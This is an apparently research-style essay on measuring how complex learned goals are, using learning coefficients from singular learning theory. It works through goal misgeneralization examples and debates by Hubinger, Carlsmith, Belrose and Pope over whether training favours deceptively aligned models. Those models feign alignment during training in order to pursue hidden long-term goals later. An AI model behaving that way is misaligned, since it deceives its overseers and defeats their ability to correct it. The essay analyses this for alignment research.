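# Comparing the complexity of learned goals by the regions of weight space that realize them

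## What is a learning coefficient, and what has it to do with goals?

In machine learning, goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give a standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated mouse in a maze by reinforcement learning, rewarding it each time it reached a piece of cheese, which they always placed in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Widening the area in which the cheese could appear during training helped, but the mouse kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until that area was quite large.

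In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the task with the cheese in the top-left corner and defined the two rival goals exactly. They define a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every step an agent might take, given the state before it, the action and the state after it. The intended goal assigns 1 to reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal assigns 1 to reaching the corner for the first time. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, any behavior that is optimal under the proxy is also optimal under the intended goal, so training on such mazes can't discourage corner-seeking. They then mixed in mazes with the cheese somewhere else. The standard training method kept producing corner-seeking agents until roughly one maze in ten had the cheese outside the corner.

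An agent that seeks the cheese and an agent that seeks the corner earn the same reward as long as the cheese is always in the corner, so reward alone cannot explain why training produces the corner-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal corner-seeking policy exists when mazes that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, but they do not address which of the available policies training favors. Langosco and colleagues conjecture that training may favor a proxy because it relies on features that are simpler than those of the intended goal, or that better suit the network and its training algorithm. The two goals are about equally simple to state in English, but a corner-seeker can ignore part of the picture that a cheese-seeker has to process. It is not obvious how much simpler this makes the computation in a given network, or how to measure the difference. Singular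 learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his students developed over about two decades, offers a measure called the learning coefficient. It describes how quickly the region of good weight settings shrinks as one requires a better fit.

### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by way of a long list of numbers, its weights. Parameter space is the set of all settings of these weights. With d weights it has d dimensions, and one trained network is a single point w in it. The training loss L(w) is the average error, on the training distribution, of the network with weights w. In the statistical setting the network assigns a probability p(x|w) to each piece of data x, and the loss is the average of −log p(x|w). If q is the distribution that the data really come from, this loss differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler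 (KL) divergence

K(w) = average over q of log [ q(x) / p(x|w) ],

a measure of how far the network's distribution lies from the true one, with value zero only where the two agree. Since the constant does not depend on w, the gap between two networks is the same whether one measures it in loss or in divergence.

The mouse learns from rewards and has no correct answers to predict. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss with regret, which is how far the expected reward falls short of the best achievable, and proves that the main results of the theory carry over to such agents under certain conditions.

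Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution φ(w) over parameters before any data arrive. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare it to the random numbers with which engineers initialize a network. After n samples the learner gives each region U of parameter space the weight

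Z(U) = ∫ over U of exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where Lₙ is the average loss on those n samples. Dividing by the same integral over the whole space gives the posterior probability of U. A region can earn a large share of the posterior by containing points of very low loss. It can also do so by containing a great many points of fairly low loss, and the learning coefficient measures this second advantage; it enters the free energy of a region, −log Z(U), as the factor that multiplies log n. Engineers do not train networks this way, of course. They use stochastic gradient descent, which moves one point downhill in small steps, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant that the parameters it finds need not be the ones that the posterior favors. That the coefficient also governs ordinary training is a hypothesis with some experimental support, not a theorem.

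### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics measured a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which works for regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. That matrix measures how fast the model's predictions change as the parameters move in each direction, and it is positive definite when every direction changes them. A model that is not regular is singular. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) states the condition in terms of the loss, requiring that there is exactly one best parameter and that the loss curves upward from it in all directions. Linear regression normally meets the condition. As data accumulate, a regular model's posterior approaches a normal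 distribution around the best parameter.

A simple example shows that neural networks are singular. Many of them use neurons that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Doubling the weights coming into such a neuron and halving the weights going out does not change what the network computes. Watanabe's survey, *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), observes more generally that regularity fails wherever a learning machine has hidden variables or a hierarchical structure.

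The doubling-and-halving trick works at nearly every point of parameter space, though, so it doesn't distinguish one solution from another. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, made this point to Filan in a podcast interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He is interested in the additional freedom that some regions have, which depends on how the networks there model the data. This freedom to move without changing the input–output behavior is called degeneracy. If corner-seeking and cheese-seeking networks differ in degeneracy, the theory can distinguish them even though they have the same parameter count.

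An older way to measure the flatness of a minimum is by the curvature of the loss there. Lau and colleagues point out that the usual formula fails in a network with even one perfectly flat direction, because it takes the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, and that determinant is zero. The trouble arises even where the set of optimal parameters is smooth, with no crossings or kinks. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) shows a posterior far from a normal distribution in such a case.

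### The exponent of a volume

Take a local minimum w₀ of the loss and a ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of those points in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w₀ by less than ε. The volume shrinks as ε does. Watanabe found the law that the shrinking follows, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to the neighborhood of a single parameter:

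V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) at w₀, and it is always rational. If λ is lower, the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so more of the neighborhood remains usable, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

One-parameter examples show how the coefficient depends on the loss. If the loss is w², the points with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval whose length is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is proportional to ε^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. When ε is 0.00000001, w must be within 0.0001 of zero for the first loss, but only within 0.01 for the second. If the loss does not depend on w, the interval does not shrink as ε does, and the coefficient is 0.

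| Loss near its minimum | Points with loss below ε | Volume, up to a constant | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | a short interval | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | a longer interval | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| no dependence on w | the whole interval | constant | 0 |
| u² + v² | a disc of radius √ε | ε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | a strip along the line u = −v | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| u²v² | a cross around both axes | ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε) | 1/2 |
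| u²v⁴ | a cross with one thicker arm | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

The disc has the same coefficient as a regular model with two parameters. Each squared term adds 1/2, and a regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2. Murfet gave Filan the example of a loss with ten parameters, only eight of which appear, each as a square. Its coefficient is 4, whereas ten squares would give 5. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) reports Watanabe's result that d/2 is also the upper bound for singular models, at least when the network can represent the true distribution exactly.

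When the loss is (u + v)², changing either parameter alone from a point of zero loss raises the loss. But a rise in u can cancel a fall in v, so only their sum matters, and the two parameters together have a learning coefficient of 1/2. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use this loss to explain why they regard the coefficient as a count of constrained directions, with less weight for directions along which the loss rises slowly. This description fits less well when the loss is a product. For u²v², the loss is zero when either u = 0 or v = 0, and the two strips of low loss around these lines overlap at the origin. The exponent is still 1/2, but the overlap adds a factor of log(1/ε), which corresponds to a multiplicity of 2.

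The exponent can also be interpreted in terms of information. Lau and colleagues count the bits needed to specify where in the ball the good parameters lie as the negative base-2 logarithm of the ratio of V(ε) to the ball's volume. With a multiplicity of 1, each further halving of an already small ε adds λ bits. If a solution has a low coefficient, its weights need little extra precision as the standard of fit rises.

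Two networks that differ only in the coordinates used to describe their weights should have the same complexity, and they do when complexity is measured by λ. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, although it generally changes the volume at any given ε. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones is one such change. Some curvature-based measures of flatness lack this invariance.

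Simplicity in this sense is relative to the network, and it can differ from simplicity in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues constructed an example. Let f₁ be a very simple function, such as the one that returns its input, and let f₂ be a random lookup table. A model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1 blends them as w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂. At w = 0 the model equals the lookup table, and small changes in w hardly affect it. The squared error grows as w¹⁶, which gives a coefficient of 1/16. At w = 1 the model equals the simple function, the squared error grows as the square of the distance from 1, and the coefficient is 1/2. By this measure the lookup table is simpler. Lau and colleagues concede that the example is contrived, since the weights of a real network work more like the source code of a program than like a setting that blends two existing functions. They think it possible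 that in real networks the coefficient tracks a notion of complexity that does not depend on the architecture. Until somebody shows this, a lower coefficient for corner-seeking would mean that corner-seeking is simple for a particular network on particular data, and one could not infer it from how simple the idea of a corner sounds.

### From one point to a region

The coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients at its optimal points, where the loss is lowest within that region. For example, the loss u²v⁴ in the last row of the table is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, it behaves like a multiple of u² near the axis u = 0, which gives a local coefficient of 1/2, and like a multiple of v⁴ near the axis v = 0, which gives 1/4. A region containing both kinds of point has coefficient 1/4, because for small ε nearly all of the low-loss volume lies along the axis v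 = 0.

A local coefficient can therefore depend on the size of the ball used to compute it. At the point u = 0, v = 1/2, a small ball gives the coefficient 1/2, whereas a ball of radius 0.6 includes part of the other axis and gives 1/4. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) concludes that anybody who uses a local coefficient has to choose a scale. Elliott and colleagues define it as the limit over ever smaller balls, and Lau and colleagues, when they connect it with the free energy, assume that the central point is at least as degenerate as every other minimum in its ball. One can check this assumption in a worked example, but generally not in a trained network with millions of weights. If someone matched a goal with a whole region, the region's most degenerate optimal points would determine its coefficient, even if they made up a tiny part of the region that no training run ever visited.

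For a real network nobody can compute these volumes, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. They start at the trained weights and take many small steps, each of which follows the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and includes a pull back toward the starting point. They average the loss over the walk, subtract the loss at the start, and multiply the difference by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. The logarithm comes from a noise level that Watanabe had proposed for a related purpose. At that noise level, a direction with quadratic loss adds about 1/2 to the estimate and a free direction adds nothing, which agrees with the volumes above. The estimate is high when nearby changes of the weights raise the loss a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review of interpretability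 research, explains the coefficient in plain language the same way. The best evidence for the method comes from deep linear networks, in which the neurons apply no nonlinear function. Theorists have worked out the true coefficients for these networks, and the estimates agreed well with them at sizes of up to 100 million parameters. For an ordinary image classifier the true value is not known, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between models that share a setting and not reading much into a single number. The method is also in doubt for larger models. Ji and colleagues report that in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the usual settings let the walk move each weight by several times its own size and change what the model predicts, while a pull strong enough to prevent this leaves an estimate that reflects only the prior.

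### A parameter and a loss, but no goal

Everything defined so far depends on a point in parameter space and a loss function, and a goal is neither. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a goal as a reward function, which assigns numbers to states and actions in a maze without referring to weights. Langosco and colleagues describe the goal that an agent appears to optimize, which they infer from its behavior in new mazes deliberately excluded from training.

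Comparing the LLCs of one trained corner-seeker and one trained cheese-seeker may not get around this, because many settings of the weights produce a cheese-seeker and they need not have the same LLC. Elliott and colleagues saw the estimated LLC drift downward late in training in gridworld agents whose behavior hardly changed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress a related difficulty, that networks with the same training loss may compute their answers in essentially different ways. They quote Watanabe to the effect that, in a singular model, one cannot tell by inspecting the parameter whether the learning has followed the designer's intention.

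The choice of loss is just as much of a problem. Suppose the cheese is always in the corner during training, and some of a cheese-seeker's weights matter only when it is elsewhere. Changing those weights doesn't affect the training loss, so they add nothing to the coefficient, even though they are what makes the network a cheese-seeker. Nearby networks with the same training loss may ignore the cheese in a new maze, and the LLC does not reflect this difference. Computing the coefficient with a loss that includes other mazes would make those weights count, but the result would then depend on which mazes are included and how often they occur. Other losses are possible too, such as the one Ji and colleagues use, which measures divergence from the trained network's own predictions instead of error on the data. Saying that seeking the corner has a lower learning coefficient than seeking the cheese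 therefore requires first deciding which parameters count as seeking the cheese and which loss should measure departures from it.

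## What do alignment arguments compare when they call one goal simpler?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) makes an influential argument that training favors a simple but unwanted goal. He compares goals by how much code it would take to write them down, and does not use learning coefficients. His concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model has an unintended goal and performs well in training because it has worked out that doing so will help it reach that goal later. During training, such a model behaves just like one with the intended goal, so, as with the mouse, performance alone cannot explain which of the two training produces.

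Hubinger looks for the explanation in inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to pick one model over another when both fit the data. In his example, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and it could use either color or shape to do so. Swapping the colors afterwards shows that the network has consistently learned color.

### Three kinds of model that do equally well

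Hubinger assumes training far more varied than the mouse's. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to run right because the coin was always at the right edge, and moving the coin around during training corrects this. Hubinger imagines engineers repeating such corrections until a model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. A corner-seeking mouse would fail in this training, but he thinks three kinds of model would succeed.

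An internally aligned model has the intended goal as its objective. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that goal. Its objective is to use what it knows about the world to find out what its designers want, and then to do it. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, usually its mother, without any inborn description of a mother. A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term objective, such as collecting gold coins, and does what its designers want during training so that it can collect coins later.

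Whether simplicity decides between them depends on how training works. The argument from simplicity applies if different training runs converge on much the same model, a view Hubinger leaned slightly toward. In that case, the outcome depends on how simple and how fast the model's algorithm is. If the outcome instead depends heavily on the path a training run takes, Hubinger thinks the order in which a model acquires its abilities matters, and he makes a separate argument for deception on that basis.

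### How the complexities are supposed to add up

Hubinger pictures a model as having three components: a world model, an optimization procedure that searches for ways to achieve a goal in that world, and an objective. He doubts that real models will look like this, but he expects conclusions drawn from the picture to generalize. On this picture,

C(model) = C(world model) + C(optimization procedure) + C(objective),

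where C is the number of bits needed to specify something. Every model that does well must understand the world and be good at planning, so he takes the world model and the optimization procedure to be essentially the same in all three cases. They cancel when one subtracts, which leaves

C(internally aligned) − C(deceptive) = C(training objective) − C(simplest long-term objective).

Hubinger compares only the simplest member of each class. The internally aligned model must contain a full description of the training objective. The corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to that objective, but the pointer must refer to the right thing in every training situation. "Whatever this person says" and "whatever the head of the company says" may agree most of the time, but a model that points to the wrong one loses performance where they differ. The complexity of both models therefore grows with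 the complexity of the training objective. The deceptive model's complexity does not, because any long-term objective will do, including a very simple one. Hubinger concludes that once the training objective is complex enough, the deceptive model is the simplest of the three.

An audience member objected that a deceptive model must be more complex, since it needs its own goal and a model of the training process. Hubinger answered by distinguishing a network's weights from its activations, the intermediate values it computes on a particular input. The weights need not contain the conclusion that playing along is a good idea, because the model can derive it each time from its objective and its world model. Deception would then take more computing time but would not make the model's description longer. A training method that favored fast algorithms would therefore count against deception, but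 Hubinger doubted that useful training methods favor speed strongly. As evidence, he showed a translation experiment in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data did worst on new data.

He does not know how large the deceptive model's advantage is. If each extra bit halves the probability that training produces a model, an advantage of 10 bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1, which he thinks engineers might overcome with modest changes. An advantage of 10,000 bits might require rebuilding the training process.

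### Several meanings of simplicity

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith says that discussions of this kind are often too vague about what simplicity means. He calls Hubinger's measure "re-writing simplicity". To compute it, one rewrites the algorithm that a network's weights implement as a program in a language such as Python, then measures the program's length. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Both measures depend on the choice of language. Theorists often ignore the choice because switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, but Carlsmith is unsure when the constant is negligible. It could matter a good deal if two goals differ by only a few dozen bits.

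He prefers "parameter simplicity", the number of parameters that a network uses to encode its algorithm. This measure doesn't require choosing an arbitrary language, and parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. He leaves open how to measure it. The learning coefficient is one candidate, since it depends on how tightly the loss constrains the weights.

Carlsmith sets aside what he calls "trivial simplicity", in which "simpler" just means "more probable". If any of a thousand townspeople may be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". Simpler outcomes are then more likely by definition, and we learn nothing about training from it. He also suspects that some people who call a schemer's goals simple (a schemer is roughly his word for a deceptively aligned model) mean that training needs little work to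 reach one of them. That is a claim about the whole set of such goals, and it doesn't imply that any one of them is simple, because a thousand complicated networks can together take up more of parameter space than one simple network.

### How large the advantage might be

Carlsmith agrees that a schemer can probably have a simpler goal than an aligned model, but thinks the difference may be very small. He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts of this complexity. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so a schemer that didn't need the concept would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

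Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of what its designers want in order to behave as they want. The relevant quantity is the complexity added by turning a concept the model already has into its goal. Carlsmith asks why this should be greater for a complicated concept than for a simple one. If the model's objective amounts to "go for that", the instruction may be equally short whatever "that" refers to.

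The arguments may be comparing the lengths of addresses, as if the model stored its concepts in a database. Suppose the intended goal is at location 12,634 and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100. The intended goal's address takes about 14 bits and the other's takes at most 7. Schemers would have the advantage because so many goals can motivate scheming that one of them is likely to have a short address. Carlsmith considers this the best version of the argument, though he warns against taking the database seriously. To bound the difference, he supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts. Any concept's address then fits in 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit the difference is at most about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion of a trillion-parameter model.

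Whether 50 parameters is a small number depends on how training responds to complexity. If each extra bit of complexity halves a model's probability, a 50-bit advantage makes the simpler goal about 10^15 times as likely, regardless of the size of the rest of the model. Carlsmith does not assume such a rule. The reason he finds most convincing for expecting training to favor simplicity is that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other work. If that is why training favors simplicity, it makes sense to measure the saving against the model's total capacity. His estimate and Hubinger's worry are therefore compatible, and they differ over an assumption about training that neither has established.

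The pointer also weakens the contrast between deceptive and aligned models. Hubinger's deceptive model infers what training rewards from its world model, so the world model must already contain an accurate account of it. An aligned model could point to the same account. Distinguishing that account from similar ones would still add complexity, as Hubinger stresses, but it may add much less than describing the training objective from scratch. Neither he nor Carlsmith has a way to measure how much it adds.

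Deception may require extra weights as well as extra time. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, which may take parameters that an aligned model doesn't need. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. A commenter on their essay replies that anyone who worries about powerful AI is already assuming models that can plan and deceive. If aligned models have these abilities too, a schemer needs no extra weights to have them, though it might still need some to use them.

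### Goals, functions or settings of the weights

Hubinger introduces his comparison with a simpler argument that just counts models. He says there is essentially one way for a model to be internally aligned, more ways for it to have a suitable pointer, and far more ways for it to be deceptive, since nearly any long-term goal is enough.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions answer all 992 training problems correctly. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to other problems. If training were equally likely to pick any of them, it would practically never produce a network that can add, yet trained networks do learn to add.

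This count treats every function as equally likely, but some functions can be produced by far more weight settings than others. Another commenter on the essay argues that simpler functions have more settings. A network that adds using a small part of its weights can leave the rest free to vary, whereas one that has memorized a long table of answers needs most of its weights for the table. Hubinger also replied that the arguments he had in mind concern parameterizations, and he agreed that counting functions does not work. But counting weight settings cannot give just one internally aligned model, because rescaling a single neuron's weights already produces infinitely many settings with the same behavior. The comparison would have to be between volumes of parameter space, which he does not estimate in his talk.

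The commenter who defends Hubinger most fully calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. A formula makes the connection plain. Suppose a specification of length ℓ has prior weight 2^(−ℓ). The weight of a set S is then

P(S) = sum over s in S of 2^(−ℓ(s)).

A set of goals can have a large weight because it contains one very short specification or many longer ones. For example, 1,024 goals that each take 10 bits more than some simple goal have the same total weight as that goal alone. Without such a prior, we can't infer from the number of goals in a set how likely training is to produce one of them.

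*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is drawn. It is 1/3 when one picks the endpoints at random, 1/2 when one picks a point along a random radius, and 1/4 when one picks the midpoint from the whole disc. Training produces settings of the weights, and describing the result by its goal discards most of that information, so evenly distributed weights could give a very uneven distribution of goals. In the discussion that follows, a critic proposes considering every assignment of weights to an enormous network instead. The author agrees that this is a more reasonable starting point but denies that the count alone would reveal much about what a particular training process selects.

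### From a goal to a set of parameters

Restating any of these comparisons in parameter space requires a rule for deciding which weight settings have a given goal. Hubinger assumes that a model contains its objective as a separate component that one could in principle read off by looking inside. Carlsmith adopts this assumption to see where it leads, but he doubts that goals will be so cleanly separable. Belrose and Pope reject it. They see attributing a goal as a way of classifying patterns of behavior, so a rule based on their view would group networks by what they do. Such a rule must cover situations outside training, because all three of Hubinger's models behave alike during training. It might still fail to distinguish an internally aligned model from a corrigibly aligned one whose pointer never goes wrong.

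Comparing sets of models by complexity requires assigning each set a number. Hubinger uses the code length of the simplest model in each class to approximate the weight of the whole class. Carlsmith also compares the simplest members, though he mostly counts parameters. The approximation is good if the shortest specifications contribute most of the sum above, but poor if most of a class's weight comes from many longer ones. The learning coefficient of a region likewise depends only on its most degenerate optimal points.

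All three models also share much of their machinery, so a difference between goals could disappear in the total complexity unless the shared machinery can be set aside. Hubinger does this by assuming that complexities add and that the shared terms are equal. Carlsmith questions the equality, because a schemer has to do additional reasoning. Belrose and Pope question the separation itself, arguing that keeping a general-purpose planner apart from a replaceable goal is inefficient and that training a whole network for its task usually works better. If they are right, changing the goal would also change the planner, and no terms would cancel exactly. It is also unclear whether learning coefficients add in the way Hubinger's complexities do.

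Finally, the argument needs some reason to think that training favors the goals that its measure ranks as simpler. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how likely gradient descent is to find a particular model with how likely one is to find it by drawing random initial weights and keeping only those that perform well. The probabilities were fairly similar. This is evidence about volumes of parameter space, and it supports a preference for short code only if functions with short code occupy larger volumes. Carlsmith mentions experiments by Mingard which suggest that they do, including one with a fully connected network and functions of binary inputs, but he had not looked into them in depth.

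Carlsmith also notes that if training selects very strongly for simple goals, it should produce schemers with the simplest long-term goal, perhaps maximizing hydrogen, even if training was entirely about gold coins. He finds this hard to believe. One could reply that goals which figure in training are simpler for the model to adopt, but the intended goal also figures in training, so it would be simpler to adopt too. Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that any known bias of training favors schemers. The evidence from random weights bears more directly on volume than on code length, which favors making the comparison in parameter space. It does not carry over directly to the learning coefficient, because two regions with the same coefficient can differ greatly in size.

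## Can a goal be identified with the parameters that behave as if they had it?

The rule that fits Belrose and Pope's view is that a network's weights have a goal if the network acts as something with that goal would. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals in much this way. Under its definition, a model's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model does the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The model does not need to represent the goal internally, and its behavior can be consistent with several goals at once.

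In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a grid earned a point for every apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed one monster each. They trained it on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present, so an agent would do well whether it always preferred shields to apples or preferred them only while there were monsters. Then they ran it for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though not to the extreme. They place it in the middle of a spectrum between the two goals.

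A rule for sorting such agents has to state the setting and how close a fit it requires. Arguments about simple and complex solutions often leave this out. For example, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare two regions of parameter space and ask the reader to think of one as a simple misaligned solution and the other as a complex aligned one. They give no procedure for deciding which parameters belong to each region.

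### From goals to policies to parameters

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Take a reward function R and a distribution Λ over situations, such as mazes, and let V(π) be the average total reward that an agent following policy π would earn under R. The policies that count as pursuing R are those that come within ε of the best:

Π(R) = { π : V(π) ≥ max V − ε }.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use sets of this form to describe what imperfect training might produce. If π_w is the policy of the network with weights w, the parameters that count as having the goal are

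W(R) = { w : π_w is within distance δ of some policy in Π(R) }.

The behavioral map takes R to W(R). If regret also serves as the distance, the second tolerance is unnecessary, and W(R) contains all parameters whose regret is at most ε. Elliott and colleagues sorted their gridworld agents less formally, by how they moved.

The result depends heavily on the choice of Λ. If the cheese is always in the corner, the map puts every optimal corner-seeker in both sets, and adding a few other mazes may not separate the two sets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale returns between 0 and 1, so a policy that acts optimally in 97% of mazes loses at most 0.03 on average, however badly it does in the rest. With a tolerance of 0.05, an optimal corner-seeker would count as a cheese-seeker if no more than 5% of the mazes in Λ distinguished the two goals.

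It also matters whether distance means lost reward or a difference in actions. Suppose the mouse's target is five squares up and five squares to the left in an empty room. On 25 squares, going up and going left are equally good, so 2^25, or about 34 million, deterministic policies are optimal and have zero regret. But if distance is the difference in action probabilities from just one of these policies, nearly all the others appear to be mistaken. A complexity computed that way would include the mouse's habit of taking a particular route, which has nothing to do with its goal. Measuring the distance to the nearest optimal policy avoids this, but requires a search over all the optimal policies.

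Whether an agent is said to have a goal can also depend on its competence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres by following an expert. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner and steadily lost points. When they instead turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They attribute a goal to the agent only in the first case, because that was the only case in which it still did something well.

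Langosco and colleagues turn this judgment into a calculation. They compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. Either the agent is trying to maximize some reward, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule without any goal. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ|R) η(R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of each candidate reward. A similar sum over fixed rules gives p_device(τ). In a small gridworld, they let the candidate rewards be "reach this square", one for each accessible square. An agent that went to the place where the goal used to be had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal-directed explanation and 30 under the other, so it was almost certainly pursuing something. An agent that had memorized a route, and moved at random when started elsewhere, scored 72 and 69, which left only about a 7% probability that it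 had a goal.

The test works because the list of candidate rewards is short and sensible. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments.

### What behavior leaves undetermined

Unless we restrict which reward functions count as goals, every policy pursues some goal, because we can always define a reward that is 1 for doing exactly what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this construction in an argument about inferring what people want from what they do. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and the planner p turns any reward function into a policy. Observers see only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and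 any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, since a planner may ignore its input and always return the same policy. So unless we assume something about how rational the agent is, its behavior does not constrain its reward function, even if we know what it would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair does not help. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given a policy, a short program can produce the planner that ignores its reward, or the made-up reward together with a planner that maximizes only the next step's reward. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward also preserves the policy, so an agent that competently seeks cheese acts just like one that hates cheese and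 systematically chooses the worst available plan. The program for the reversed pair is only a few instructions longer. They also argue that the pair most of us would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but this claim is less secure because it rests on qualitative arguments about human biases.

The behavioral map avoids the problem by fixing the planner. It assumes that an agent with goal R performs nearly as well as possible according to R, so the cheese-hater that always fails is not in the cheese-hating set. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, which observation cannot establish. It seems reasonable for comparing trained networks that perform well, but it excludes a network that wants the cheese but often gets lost. The map also goes only from goals to sets of parameters, so a network can belong to several sets without our having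 to decide which goal is the real one.

Even for perfectly optimal agents, many rewards lead to the same behavior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how many. A familiar case is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states in which the episode has ended, and replace the reward for going from s to s′ by

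R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount applied to each later step. One could use this to pay the mouse for getting closer to the cheese and charge it for moving away. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the mouse cannot influence. Every policy's total from a given start changes by the same amount, and their ranking does not change.

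Skalse and colleagues prove that the full set of optimal policies determines the reward only up to a much larger family of changes. We can construct a member of this family by assigning any value Ψ(s) to each state, then choosing rewards so that each optimal action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals Ψ(s), while the same sum for every other action falls short of Ψ(s) by some positive amount. In a grid with 100 squares and four moves, specifying the average reward of each move from each square takes 400 numbers. If one move is optimal on each square, there are 100 values and 300 shortfalls to choose, which is also 400 numbers. The optimal policy does not fix any of these numbers and only requires the shortfalls to be positive.

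Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity does not matter when all the compatible rewards lead to the same result. With zero tolerance, the behavioral map sends all of them to the same parameters, so a learning coefficient belongs to the whole family and it makes no sense to ask which member is simpler. With a positive tolerance, which also admits nearly optimal policies, W(R) can differ between rewards that have the same optimal policies. Suppose one reward is given only for reaching the cheese, and another adds a large penalty for entering the last square of a certain dead end. No optimal mouse goes there, so the optimal policies are the same. But a mouse that occasionally wanders in is nearly optimal under the first reward and far from optimal under the second.

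The families also depend on the environment. A reward for passing through walls has no effect on behavior if the walls are solid. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this: if the effects of actions change between training and deployment, two rewards that were equivalent in training can make entirely different actions optimal. Langosco and colleagues found a concrete case in CoinRun. Their agent, trained with the coin next to the wall at the end of each level, could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the component trained to predict future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A rule based on actions assigns this agent the goal of moving right and disregards the critic's higher estimates near the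 wall.

### Goals that agree on every training input

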